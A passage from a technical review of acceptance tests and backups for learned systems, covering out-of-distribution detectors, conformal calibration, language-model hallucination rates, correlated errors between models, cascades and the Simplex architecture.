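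Failures overlapped more among the AI versions of the launch interceptor program than among the students' versions, but less among the AI solutions to the 3n+1 puzzle than among the human ones, so these studies do not show whether AI programs in general are more or less likely than human ones to fail together. Engineers who want an AI-written alternate should therefore measure how often it fails on the inputs that make their primary fail.

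### From faulty code to unknown inputs

None of these experiments compared weakening with switching on the same inputs, but they show when each response worked. An alternate corrected most failures when its faults differed from the primary's and something reliably detected the failure. Continuing after an error worked for servers because an error in one request rarely affected the next and the programs could already handle bad requests.

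The specification covered every input in the programming experiments, including those unfamiliar to some programmers. A programmer who forgot that three points can form an angle of 180 degrees could have found the case there. But there may be no document that specifies the correct response to an unknown input, and then nobody can use a reference program to determine which version is right.

Most of the students' programs were wrong on fewer than one input in a thousand, so even a backup with 26 times the usual failure rate was nearly always right. On unknown inputs, the primary and the backup may both be wrong far more often, in which case the backup would help less. Kelly's experiment, whose inputs may have been difficult, suggests this.

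Faults in code and errors in learned models also have different causes. A programmer can avoid a colleague's mistake by thinking of the missing case, and changing a few lines usually corrects a fault once someone finds it. A learned model's behaviour depends on its training data, so two vision models from separate teams can share a gap in that data, and neither contains a faulty line to find. Programs written by language models are an intermediate case because they are ordinary code with ordinary faults, but the models that wrote them learned from much of the same material.

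## Benchmark tests of detectors for unknown inputs

No simple rule can check whether a camera image shows a red light, so acceptance tests for learned models usually rely on a score. The score measures how unusual the input is or how unsure the model is of its answer, and the system rejects the input if the score crosses a threshold. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection because it looks for inputs from outside the distribution of the training data. They compare detectors on benchmarks that mix ordinary test images with images from other collections.

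In their University of York survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) distinguish between filters, which are part of the model, and wrappers, which are separate algorithms placed around it. A filter is efficient because the system runs only one algorithm, but its performance depends closely on the model's. If a snowdrift and a pavement produce similar signals inside the model, a filter that uses those signals will probably fail along with the model, accepting the snowdrift when the model mistakes it for pavement. A wrapper is more independent of the model but adds a second algorithm to run.

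### Scores based on probability, energy and distance

The simplest score is the highest class probability. A classifier first calculates a number for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

As in Chow's rule, the system accepts the input if the largest of these probabilities exceeds a threshold, so an input that belongs to none of the classes can still pass.

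The energy score avoids part of this problem by using the size of the logits as well as the differences between them:

E = −ln Σ exp(z_j)

Suppose the logits for red, amber and green are 9, 3 and 2 for a red light, and 2, −4 and −5 for a shop sign. The logits differ by the same amounts in both images, so the highest class probability is 0.997 for both. The energy is −9.0 for the red light and −2.0 for the shop sign, so a threshold of −5 separates them. An unfamiliar image can still produce large logits if it triggers a few very strong signals inside the model. The ReAct method therefore limits the highest values in the model's last layer before calculating the score.

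Other detectors measure the distance to the training examples. The model summarises each image as a list of numbers, called features. Engineers calculate the average features μ_k of each class and a matrix S that describes how widely the features vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of an image with features h is then:

d² = the smallest value, over all classes k, of (h − μ_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

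The matrix gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. Suppose two unrelated features of red lights average 4 and 1, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An image at (5, 1) is one standard deviation from the average, so its d² is 1. An image at (4, 1.5) is closer in ordinary distance but five standard deviations away, so its d² is 25.

### Measuring the two kinds of error

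Researchers commonly compare detectors by setting each one's threshold to accept 95% of normal inputs, then reporting the false acceptance rate, which is the share of unknown inputs the detector also accepts. If a detector accepts 950 of 1,000 normal images and 450 of 1,000 unknown ones, its false acceptance rate is 45%.

FPR95 is a detector's error rate on one kind of input, normal or unknown, when it judges 95% of the other kind correctly. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the usual definition, the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%, which doesn't specify whether normal or unknown inputs count as positive. The evaluation code of OpenOOD, a widely used collection of benchmarks, treats unknown inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. A perfect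 detector has an FPR95 of 0%, and one that guesses at random has 95%.

The other usual measure, AUROC, covers all thresholds at once. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen unknown input as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

A detector's practical value depends on how common unknown inputs are, but neither measure does. The table below uses invented counts for a million inputs, of which 1,000 are unknown.

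| Normal inputs kept | Normal inputs rejected | Unknown inputs rejected | Unknown inputs accepted | Unknown inputs among all rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99,900 | 700 | 300 | 0.7% |
| 95% | 49,950 | 550 | 450 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 9,990 | 300 | 700 | 2.9% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 100 | 900 | 9.1% |

At the 95% setting, about 99 of every 100 rejections are false. A car that tested ten images a second would reject a normal one every two seconds, far too often to call a remote worker each time. At the 99.9% setting, false alarms become rare, but nine in ten unknown inputs pass.

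The best setting depends on the costs of switching and of errors. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that switching to a backup costs 10 and an error costs 1,000. Suppose also that the backup is always right, and that the primary is right on all normal inputs but wrong on half of the unknown ones. Loosening the test from 95% to 99% avoids about 40,000 needless switches, which saves 400,000, but it also accepts 250 more unknown inputs, which adds 125,000 in expected error costs. Loosening it further, to 99.9%, saves only about 90,000 in switching costs and adds 100,000 in expected error costs, so 99% is the best of the four settings. If an error cost 10,000, the strictest setting would be best.

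Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers specify a detector's two error rates instead of just asking for a robust detector. The table shows that engineers also need to estimate how often unknown inputs occur. With the original costs, 90% would be the best setting if unknown inputs were ten times as common.

A vehicle can reduce false alarms by waiting until several images in a row look unusual, but waiting takes time, and successive images of the same scene tend to cause the same mistake. Most detection methods in the survey do not take time into account. One that does, by Kaur and colleagues, makes predictions on successive windows of data and combines them in one statistical test.

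### Results for inputs near to and far from the training data

Benchmarks divide unknown images into near and far. Near images show new kinds of object but look much like the training images, whereas far images also differ in their general appearance. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the photographs in the 100 other classes of CIFAR-100 are near, and the handwritten digits of MNIST are far. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of larger photographs, the NINCO collection is near, and close-up photographs of textures are far.

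*AOE* (2026) reports average results for the highest class probability across several collections of unknown images. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a detector built on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The detector compares each image with descriptions of known classes and of other things.

| Normal images | Unknown images | Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
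| CIFAR-10 | Near, average | Highest class probability | 88% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far, average | Highest class probability | 91% | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near, average | Highest class probability | 80% | 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far, average | Highest class probability | 78% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | CLIP with descriptions | 92% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST (far) | CLIP with descriptions | 100% | 0% |
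| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | CLIP with descriptions | 84% | 60% |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST (far) | CLIP with descriptions | 99.97% | 0.01% |
| ImageNet | NINCO (near) | CLIP with descriptions | 84% | 61% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | CLIP with descriptions | 97% | 18% |

The CLIP detector flags handwritten digits as unknown almost perfectly, but its FPR95 on near images is about 60% in two of the three comparisons. The near results are probably more relevant to driverless cars, which are more likely to encounter an unfamiliar type of vehicle than handwritten digits. The far results may also overstate the detector's performance, because CLIP learned from so many images that the "unknown" ones may not be new to it.

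The highest class probability is slightly worse at detecting far images than near ones when the normal images come from CIFAR-100. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs of 78% and 82% on the two near collections and between 76% and 79% on the four far ones. The figures are probably low because the classifier is right on only 77% of ordinary CIFAR-100 images, compared with 95% for CIFAR-10. It is often unsure about normal images, so its uncertainty is a poor sign that an image is new.

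Newer methods improve on these results, but the best method depends on the kind of unknown input. *RankOOD* (2025) reports an AUROC of 84% and an FPR95 of 47% on far images for CIFAR-100, second only to G-ODIN. On near images, however, G-ODIN was the worst method for every set of normal images tested. In *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a method that compares images with class averages was tested on ImageNet. It does considerably better than the highest class probability on far images, especially textures, but consistently worse on SSB-hard, a collection of near images. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also finds that several existing methods work better on particular collections, and aims instead for steady average performance across all of them.

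Engineers who choose a detector by its benchmark score assume that future unknown inputs will resemble those in the benchmark. A steady average score reduces the risk of a bad choice, but no set of test images can represent every input that nobody anticipated.

### Why an unusual input is not the same as a wrong answer

The benchmarks above count a rejection as correct whenever the image comes from the unknown collection, even if the model would have classified it correctly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) propose instead judging a detector by how many of the model's errors it rejects and how many correct answers it accepts, because a detector's purpose is to stop wrong answers.

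They point out that the boundary between usual and unusual inputs is often arbitrary. In their example, a classifier is right on 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. When they brighten the images in three steps, its accuracy falls to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. The images become gradually stranger, and no single step makes them unknown. It is much easier to define whether the model classifies an image correctly, provided someone knows the correct label.

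To measure the difference between the two goals, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every unknown image and accepted every normal one. They paired each of three collections of normal images with nine collections of unknown ones: three with new classes, three with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three modified by an attacker's algorithm. With two classifiers, this gave 54 test cases.

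Even this detector missed some of the classifiers' errors, because classifiers also make mistakes on normal images. It missed more than 7% of the errors in most of the tests with new classes, and it missed more in the tests with altered and attacked images. It also rejected many altered images that the classifiers had identified correctly.

The brightness figures show how this happens. The classifier makes 630 errors on 10,000 ordinary images and 4,480 on the same images at the middle level of brightening. A perfect detector of unusual images would reject all the brightened ones, catching 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88%, but it would also discard 5,520 correct answers.

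These figures depend on the mix of images. If 1,000 of a million inputs were unknown, a classifier with a 6.3% error rate on normal inputs would make about 63,000 errors on them. If it also failed on every unknown input, the perfect detector would catch only 1.6% of all errors. If the classifier's error rate on normal inputs were 0.01%, the detector would catch 91%. Detecting unknown inputs is therefore most useful when the primary is already very reliable on normal ones.

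Such a detector would miss some errors, as Hodge and colleagues' example of a program that reads European traffic signs shows. A good detector might flag a Chinese sign, which is outside the conditions the system was meant for, or a rare European sign, which may appear in only a few training images. But the program may also have failed to learn a particular sign because engineers chose training settings that gave the best overall score. The detector may not flag that sign, because it can look ordinary.

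Checks on results can catch some of these errors. Dario and colleagues describe monitors that look for objects with an implausible size or location, labels that change from one image to the next, and objects that suddenly disappear. These checks are closer to a recovery block's acceptance test because they can reject a wrong answer about a familiar input. They miss plausible errors that stay the same across images.

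### Predicting errors on new data

Errors are still hard to predict when detectors are judged by them. Engineers can study the mistakes a model makes on normal images, but its mistakes on unknown inputs may look different. For example, a classifier may have low confidence in its label for a blurred cat but complete confidence that a shop sign is a red light.

Guérin and colleagues' own results show this difficulty. One of their detectors, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest box around the features of each class's training images and rejects anything that falls outside. On average across the 54 cases, it caught 75% of the classifiers' errors, and 68% of its rejections were errors. The researchers then rebuilt the boxes without the training images that the classifier had got wrong (127 of 50,000 for one classifier). This made the boxes tighter and raised the share of errors caught to 77%, with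 almost no change in the share of rejections that were errors. The improved detector still missed nearly a quarter of the errors, and the classifier had been right about roughly a third of the inputs it rejected.

The other five detectors in that study needed a threshold, and the researchers chose the one that best balanced errors caught against needless rejections on the test images. Engineers cannot choose a threshold this way for inputs they have never seen. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, also judges a detector by whether it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, however familiar the input is.

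Mistakes in the training labels make detector performance even harder to predict. Hodge and colleagues describe an experiment in which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 20 detection methods on classifiers trained with unreliable labels. Performance fell clearly and unpredictably, and many methods could not tell misclassified normal images from unknown ones. This matters less if the system treats both in the same way. But a system that loosens the test for unusual inputs it considers harmless, as the 2018 proposal suggests, may also loosen it for an ordinary input that the model has misclassified.

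Detectors also rank differently on catching errors than on spotting unusual images. Outside-the-Box was clearly the most cautious of the six methods on catching errors but not on spotting unusual images. An engineer should therefore test a detector with the actual primary, on both familiar and altered inputs, and count the errors the detector misses.

### Answering only when confident

A model that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold is doing what researchers call selective prediction. Two numbers describe its performance: the share of inputs it answers, called coverage, and the error rate among those answers, called selective risk. If κ(x) is the model's confidence on input x and τ is the threshold:

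coverage = P(κ(x) ≥ τ)

selective risk = P(wrong answer, given that κ(x) ≥ τ)

Suppose a program gets 60 of 1,000 images wrong, and 40 of those errors are among the 200 images it is least confident about. If it answers every time, its error rate is 6%. If it declines those 200 images, it answers 80% with an error rate of 20/800, or 2.5%. Repeating this for every confidence threshold gives a curve of error rate against the share of images answered. As the program declines more images, the error rate falls steeply at first if its errors are concentrated among its least confident answers, and stays flat if its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right.

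Engineers usually measure this curve on ordinary data, but both numbers can change when the data shift. On Guérin and colleagues' brightest images, for example, the classifier is wrong 62% of the time if it answers every time. If its confidence still ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the classifier could answer 38% of the images without an error. If its confidence were unrelated to correctness, the classifier would be wrong on 62% of the images it answered, however many it declined. A threshold chosen to give a 1% error rate on ordinary images may therefore give a much higher rate on these.

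A shift may also leave the test safe but make it reject so many inputs that it is of little use. If bright sunlight lowers the model's confidence on every image, the system may hand most of them to a backup, including many it would have classified correctly. Engineers can measure this fall in coverage without knowing the right answers, but they need those answers to measure a rise in selective risk. A system that answers as often as before may therefore have become much less accurate without engineers noticing.

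### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Instead of one answer, the system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A common version works as follows:

1. Engineers set aside n examples with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. For each example, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high value means that the model did badly.
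3. To allow an error rate of α, they sort these values and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this value q.
4. For a new input, the system includes every answer whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 99 examples and an α of 0.1, q is the 90th smallest value. If q is 0.7, the system includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. If it assigns a light probabilities of 0.60 for red, 0.35 for amber and 0.05 for green, the set is {red, amber}. The system can act if the set contains only one answer and otherwise switch to a backup.

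The guarantee holds because the new input is in effect one more draw from the same source as the 99 examples. Its value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the combined values, so it falls within the first 90 at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. It requires only that the examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information about their values.

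An unknown input breaks this assumption because it comes from a different source than the examples. If engineers collected all 99 examples in daylight, an image taken in fog is not equally likely to take each of the 100 places. If a traffic light is unlit, no set drawn from red, amber and green can contain the right answer.

The guarantee can also hold while the system fails on every unknown input, because it applies to the average over all inputs. If one input in a thousand is unknown, failing on all the unknown ones lowers the average by only about 0.1 percentage points. The 90% also applies to all the sets together, so sets that contain a single answer may be wrong more than 10% of the time.

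Engineers can partly correct for a shift if they know how it has changed the mix of inputs. If foggy images are twice as common in service as in the examples, each foggy example can count double. This works if the right answer for a given image has not changed, but it cannot help if the examples contain no fog. Another method adjusts the threshold after each error, so that the sets grow when errors become too frequent. It can control the error rate over a long period, but the system must find out the right answers afterwards, and the method cannot prevent the first errors after a shift.

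A related use of the method gives a narrower guarantee that does not depend on unknown inputs. Engineers calculate an unusualness score for 999 normal examples and reject a new input if its score is among the ten highest of the 1,000, including its own. A normal input then has at most a 1% chance of rejection, as long as normal inputs do not change. The guarantee does not limit false acceptances, because an unknown input with an ordinary score will pass.

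### How often language models guess

A language model can decline a question it cannot answer, so how often it answers wrongly shows how leniently it accepts its own answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark that measures this with factual questions. All but three of the models tested at the time were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

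Artificial Analysis defines a model's "hallucination rate" as its number of wrong answers divided by its total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. According to the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest rates at the start of November 2026 were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

Other leading models were far more lenient. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures predate an October revision of the benchmark that removed questions that had become too easy, so they are not exactly comparable with the Gemini 4 figures.

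A model can become less lenient without giving fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that, among the questions it didn't answer correctly, this model gave a wrong answer to 50% instead of declining to answer, compared with 88% for the previous version. Both versions answered about 53% of all questions correctly, so wrong answers fell from about 41 per 100 questions to about 24. Raising a confidence threshold would normally have reduced the number of correct answers too, so the newer model probably also became better at separating questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't. GPT-6 Astra even answered four percentage points more of the questions correctly than its predecessor.

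The benchmark's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. If a benchmark counted only right answers, guessing could never lower the score.

The published figures suggest that Gemini 4 Carbon is more cautious than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 but answers fewer questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and scored 46, so it must have answered about 22% incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 with a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly.

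| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Wrong as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24% |

Fable gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions and about 17 more wrong ones. Answering more often is better than declining only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. This might be true for someone collecting ideas to check later, but not for a system that acts on each answer.

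The hallucination rate does not count false rejections, the questions a model declined although it would have answered them correctly, so a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rate also covers a different set of questions for each model, since a model that knows more is left with harder ones. Most of the questions are ordinary in form, so a model that declines an obscure question about law may still accept its own answer to an input unlike anything in its training data.

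## Tests of whether a second learned model makes the same mistakes

When an acceptance test rejects a learned model's answer, the system can switch to a second learned model as a backup. As with independently written programs, the benefit depends on how often the backup fails on the same inputs as the first model.

Researchers often describe the overlap with an error correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If both models have the same error rate e, the chance that the backup is wrong when the primary is wrong is:

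e + ρ(1 − e)

If both models have an error rate of 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the backup is also wrong on 55% of the inputs the primary gets wrong. It therefore corrects 45% of the primary's errors, half as many as it would if the two models' errors were independent.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Another measure, for multiple-choice questions, is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. A system that detects errors by comparing the two models' answers does not detect these errors, because the answers match.

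A question with four options has three wrong ones. Suppose two models both answer incorrectly, and each independently picks one of the wrong options with equal probability. Whichever option the first model picks, the second has a 1/3 chance of picking the same one.

But wrong options are rarely equally attractive. If one draws 70% of the wrong answers and the other two draw 15% each, two models that err independently will agree in 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5% of the cases where both are wrong. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning about proverbs, found that the most popular wrong option drew more than half of the wrong answers even in Amharic, where the models did little better than guessing. Having few wrong answers to count can also produce this result, since the most popular of three wrong options gets 63% of three random guesses on average.

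Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured agreement on two public collections of answers:

| Collection | Models | Questions | Agreement when both err | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance level is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Nearly all pairs of models exceeded chance. The researchers also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description, and the models' deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

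Sharing a developer raised agreement by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 8 on Hugging Face. The regression also implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 5 points more often on Hugging Face and 13 on Helm.

Models from different developers can make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An engineer who used one as the backup for the other would in effect have two copies of the same model.

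Shared mistakes also weaken acceptance tests that rely on a second model. When Kim and colleagues used models to judge other models' answers, each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

### Whether stronger models grow more alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 language models. They compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, and the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions.

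More recent models make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. With an error rate of 8%, the formula above gives a 60% chance that the backup is wrong when the primary is. Switching between these models would therefore correct only about 40% of the primary's errors.

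A weaker model can correct more of a leading model's errors than another leading model can. Hossain and colleagues also tested three Gemini models and five small open-weight models, which anyone can download. The small models were wrong 34% of the time, but their errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of the six leading models. These averages imply that a small model fails on about 43% of the cases a leading model gets wrong, while another leading model fails on about 50%.

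The small model is still a poor choice if the acceptance test often rejects correct answers. It would get about 33% of those inputs wrong, compared with 6% for another leading model. By these figures, the small model is the better backup only if at least 80% of the rejected answers are wrong. For the Outside-the-Box image detector described earlier, 68% were wrong.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an exception to the trend that better models make more similar mistakes. The errors of the two best models, a Claude and a Gemini, had a correlation of 0.12 across 62 tasks, while the correlations among the weaker models averaged 0.90. One pair tested on so few tasks is weak evidence against a trend found across hundreds of models, but it shows that a strong model can have a strong backup with different weaknesses.

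Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, report that leading models give different answers to 16–38% of the questions in a large benchmark, and conclude that the models make different mistakes. But this rate of disagreement is compatible with a high error correlation, since two independent models that are each right on 70% of ten-option questions would disagree on about half of them.

A person may be a more independent backup than a second model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found that the models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from earlier research, whose questions may have been easier or harder to predict.

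### Shared flaws or difficult questions

Models may fail together because they share a flaw or because some questions are hard for any model. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that earlier studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues, did not separate these explanations. They estimated the chance of a right answer as:

P(right) = σ(aθ + d)

θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. On Helm, adjusting for question difficulty removed most of the excess agreement and made it slightly negative for some pairs of models. On Hugging Face, some excess agreement remained, and the models formed clusters that seemed to follow their developers and families.

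The method can also hide shared flaws, because it infers a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model misses a question because of the same gap in training, the method classifies the question as hard. OpenAI's models seemed independent when Jo and colleagues analysed only those, but the excess agreement appeared once they added other companies' models.

Hossain and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using the small models to estimate difficulty for the leading ones. The correlation among the leading models barely changed on one dataset (0.465 to 0.467) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Difficulty therefore seems to explain little of this correlation, unless what is hard for a leading model differs from what is hard for a small one.

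A backup is equally unhelpful whether it fails because the input is hard or because it shares a flaw with the first model. Different training data may remove a shared flaw, but a hard input may require more information. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), every model misclassified the same 823 images of skin, when at most about three would be expected by chance. That estimate assumes all images are equally difficult. If some images do not show enough for a diagnosis, a tissue sample might help, but another model trained on similar images will not.

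### Cascades and deferral

A cascade switches models to save computing power. A small model answers if its highest class probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the input to a larger one. When the backup is a human expert, researchers call the arrangement learning to defer.

Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested whether such a rule still works on altered images. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the small model alone was right 75% of the time and the large one 94%. The cascade reached 92% with about 60% of the large model's energy use. The researchers then kept its threshold of 0.7 and degraded the images, which caused three kinds of failure:

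- **Poor choice of what to pass on.** With light noise on CIFAR-10 images, the large model was still right 84% of the time and the small one 67%. But the small model's confidence had become a poor guide to its errors, and the cascade lost about 19 percentage points of accuracy that better choices would have recovered.
- **A backup that fails too.** With severe noise on CIFAR-100 images, both models were right less than 10% of the time, so passing inputs on achieved almost nothing.
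- **Too few inputs passed on.** When CIFAR-10 images deteriorated gradually over 30 frames, the share that the small model passed on fell from 51% to between 34% and 39%. Accuracy fell to 80–85%. The answers also changed less from frame to frame, so the cascade looked more stable while it was getting worse.

In the gradual case, the fixed threshold had the effect of a weakened test, although nobody had changed it. An engineer who monitored only the number of requests for help would have seen an apparent improvement.

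A low confidence score also doesn't show whether the backup will do better. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) proposes estimating the chance that the small model is wrong and the large one is right. Such a rule would keep the CIFAR-100 cascade from passing on images that neither model can classify. But engineers have to train it on examples, and it may fail on new inputs too. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that learned rules struggled on blurred and noisy images. Lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes even made one of them defer less.

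The expert's reliability can change too. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most deferral rules assume it is fixed, although people get tired. Their rule uses the expert's recent right and wrong decisions, and it outperformed earlier methods in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. The rule requires feedback on whether those decisions were right, which may take too long to get in a moving vehicle.

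### Retraining, changing the design and changing the sensor

Engineers can make models differ on purpose. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that models share fewer errors the more their training methods and data differ, and that combining their answers in an ensemble then helps more.

The simplest way to make a second model different is to train the same design again from a different random starting point. According to *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025), models retrained this way share fewer mistakes than variants of a single trained model, but they still share many. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two language models that differed only in their random training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

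In *ST-LoRA* (2026), a study of crop images, ensembles were more robust to shifted inputs when their members trained on differently altered images than when the members differed only in their training schedule. The performance of one of the models still dropped under strong changes in brightness and contrast.

*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) uses little computation to make variants of one network that agree on normal data but can disagree on unfamiliar data. Such variants are more useful as an acceptance test than as backups, because their disagreement can reveal an unknown input but doesn't show which answer is right.

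In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) found that using different object detectors reduced shared errors more than moving the camera in a driving simulation. They started with one detector, YOLOv8n, and one central camera, then added either other detectors or cameras up to 60 centimetres to the side. The table shows the share of detections that every version got wrong, and a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1 for a system that keeps every version's detections.

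| System | Wrong in every version | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, one camera | 19% | 0.52 |
| One detector, two cameras | 16% | 0.44 |
| One detector, five cameras | 10% | 0.39 |
| Two detectors, one camera | 10% | 0.58 |
| Five detectors, one camera | 4% | 0.56 |

The fall in common errors is somewhat overstated because each added version also contributes its own false detections to the total. The extra cameras lowered accuracy partly because the researchers scored them against what the central camera could see. The best single detector, RetinaNet, scored 0.59, higher than any system in the table. Only a majority vote among four detectors did better in this series, with 0.61.

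Models with different designs did not always share fewer errors. FCOS and SSD shared errors on only 7% of detections, but SSD and YOLOv5n, which have different designs, shared them on 16%, the highest rate among the 21 pairs. Similarly, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using a language model from another family as the checker did not reduce shared errors, and that the gains were largest where the measured errors differed most.

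The simulation results are averages over one virtual town. Testing on data from places absent from the training set is harder. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compared ten designs that classified land in images of such places. Their accuracy varied widely, but all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, and errors overlapped more among the four best designs than among all ten.

Retraining or redesigning the backup model cannot recover information that the camera image lacks. Only a different sensor can provide new information, such as a radar echo when glare washes out the camera image. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) similarly argues that different language models can fail together when they rely on the same faulty evidence.

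The same condition can affect several sensors in different ways. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) explains that in fog or heavy rain a camera may miss a real object, while lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may report a false one because particles in the air reflect its light. A system that compares the two would detect the conflict but could not safely rely on either.

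Sensors can also share faults in the equipment that connects them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that software may freeze or delay the data before the system combines it, and that a calibration error can put objects in the wrong place while every sensor appears healthy. A lidar backup that relies on the same faulty calibration as the camera may also steer around the wrong spot.

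Retraining is usually the cheapest way to obtain a backup because it needs no new design or hardware, but it leaves gaps in the training data unless engineers also change the data. A new design can remove weaknesses of the old one. A new sensor can supply missing information, but it requires extra hardware and a model trained to interpret the sensor's data. None of these experiments measured how often camera and lidar models fail together on unfamiliar scenes. Engineers could estimate this by running a lidar model on recordings of scenes where the camera model failed.

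## Simulations and vehicle trials of controllers that switch to a backup

A backup controller only needs to keep the system safe. It can perform worse than the primary controller and even leave the task unfinished. Stopping a car is much simpler than driving it through a city, so engineers may be able to prove that a braking program works even if they can prove little about the driving software. Researchers have tested controllers with such backups in simulators, on a drone and on a test track.

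### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the idea of switching to a backup controller in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes the resulting design, the Simplex architecture, as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates switching to a backup with a sorting program much like Melliar-Smith's. An unverified fast routine sorts the list, and a verified bubble sort is the backup. A small verified program prevents the fast routine from adding, deleting or changing items, so it can only rearrange them. It therefore cannot produce the wrong list (2, 4, 4, 10), which passed Melliar-Smith's test because its sum was right. The acceptance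 test needs to check only that the list is in order, and a timer detects when the fast routine takes too long.

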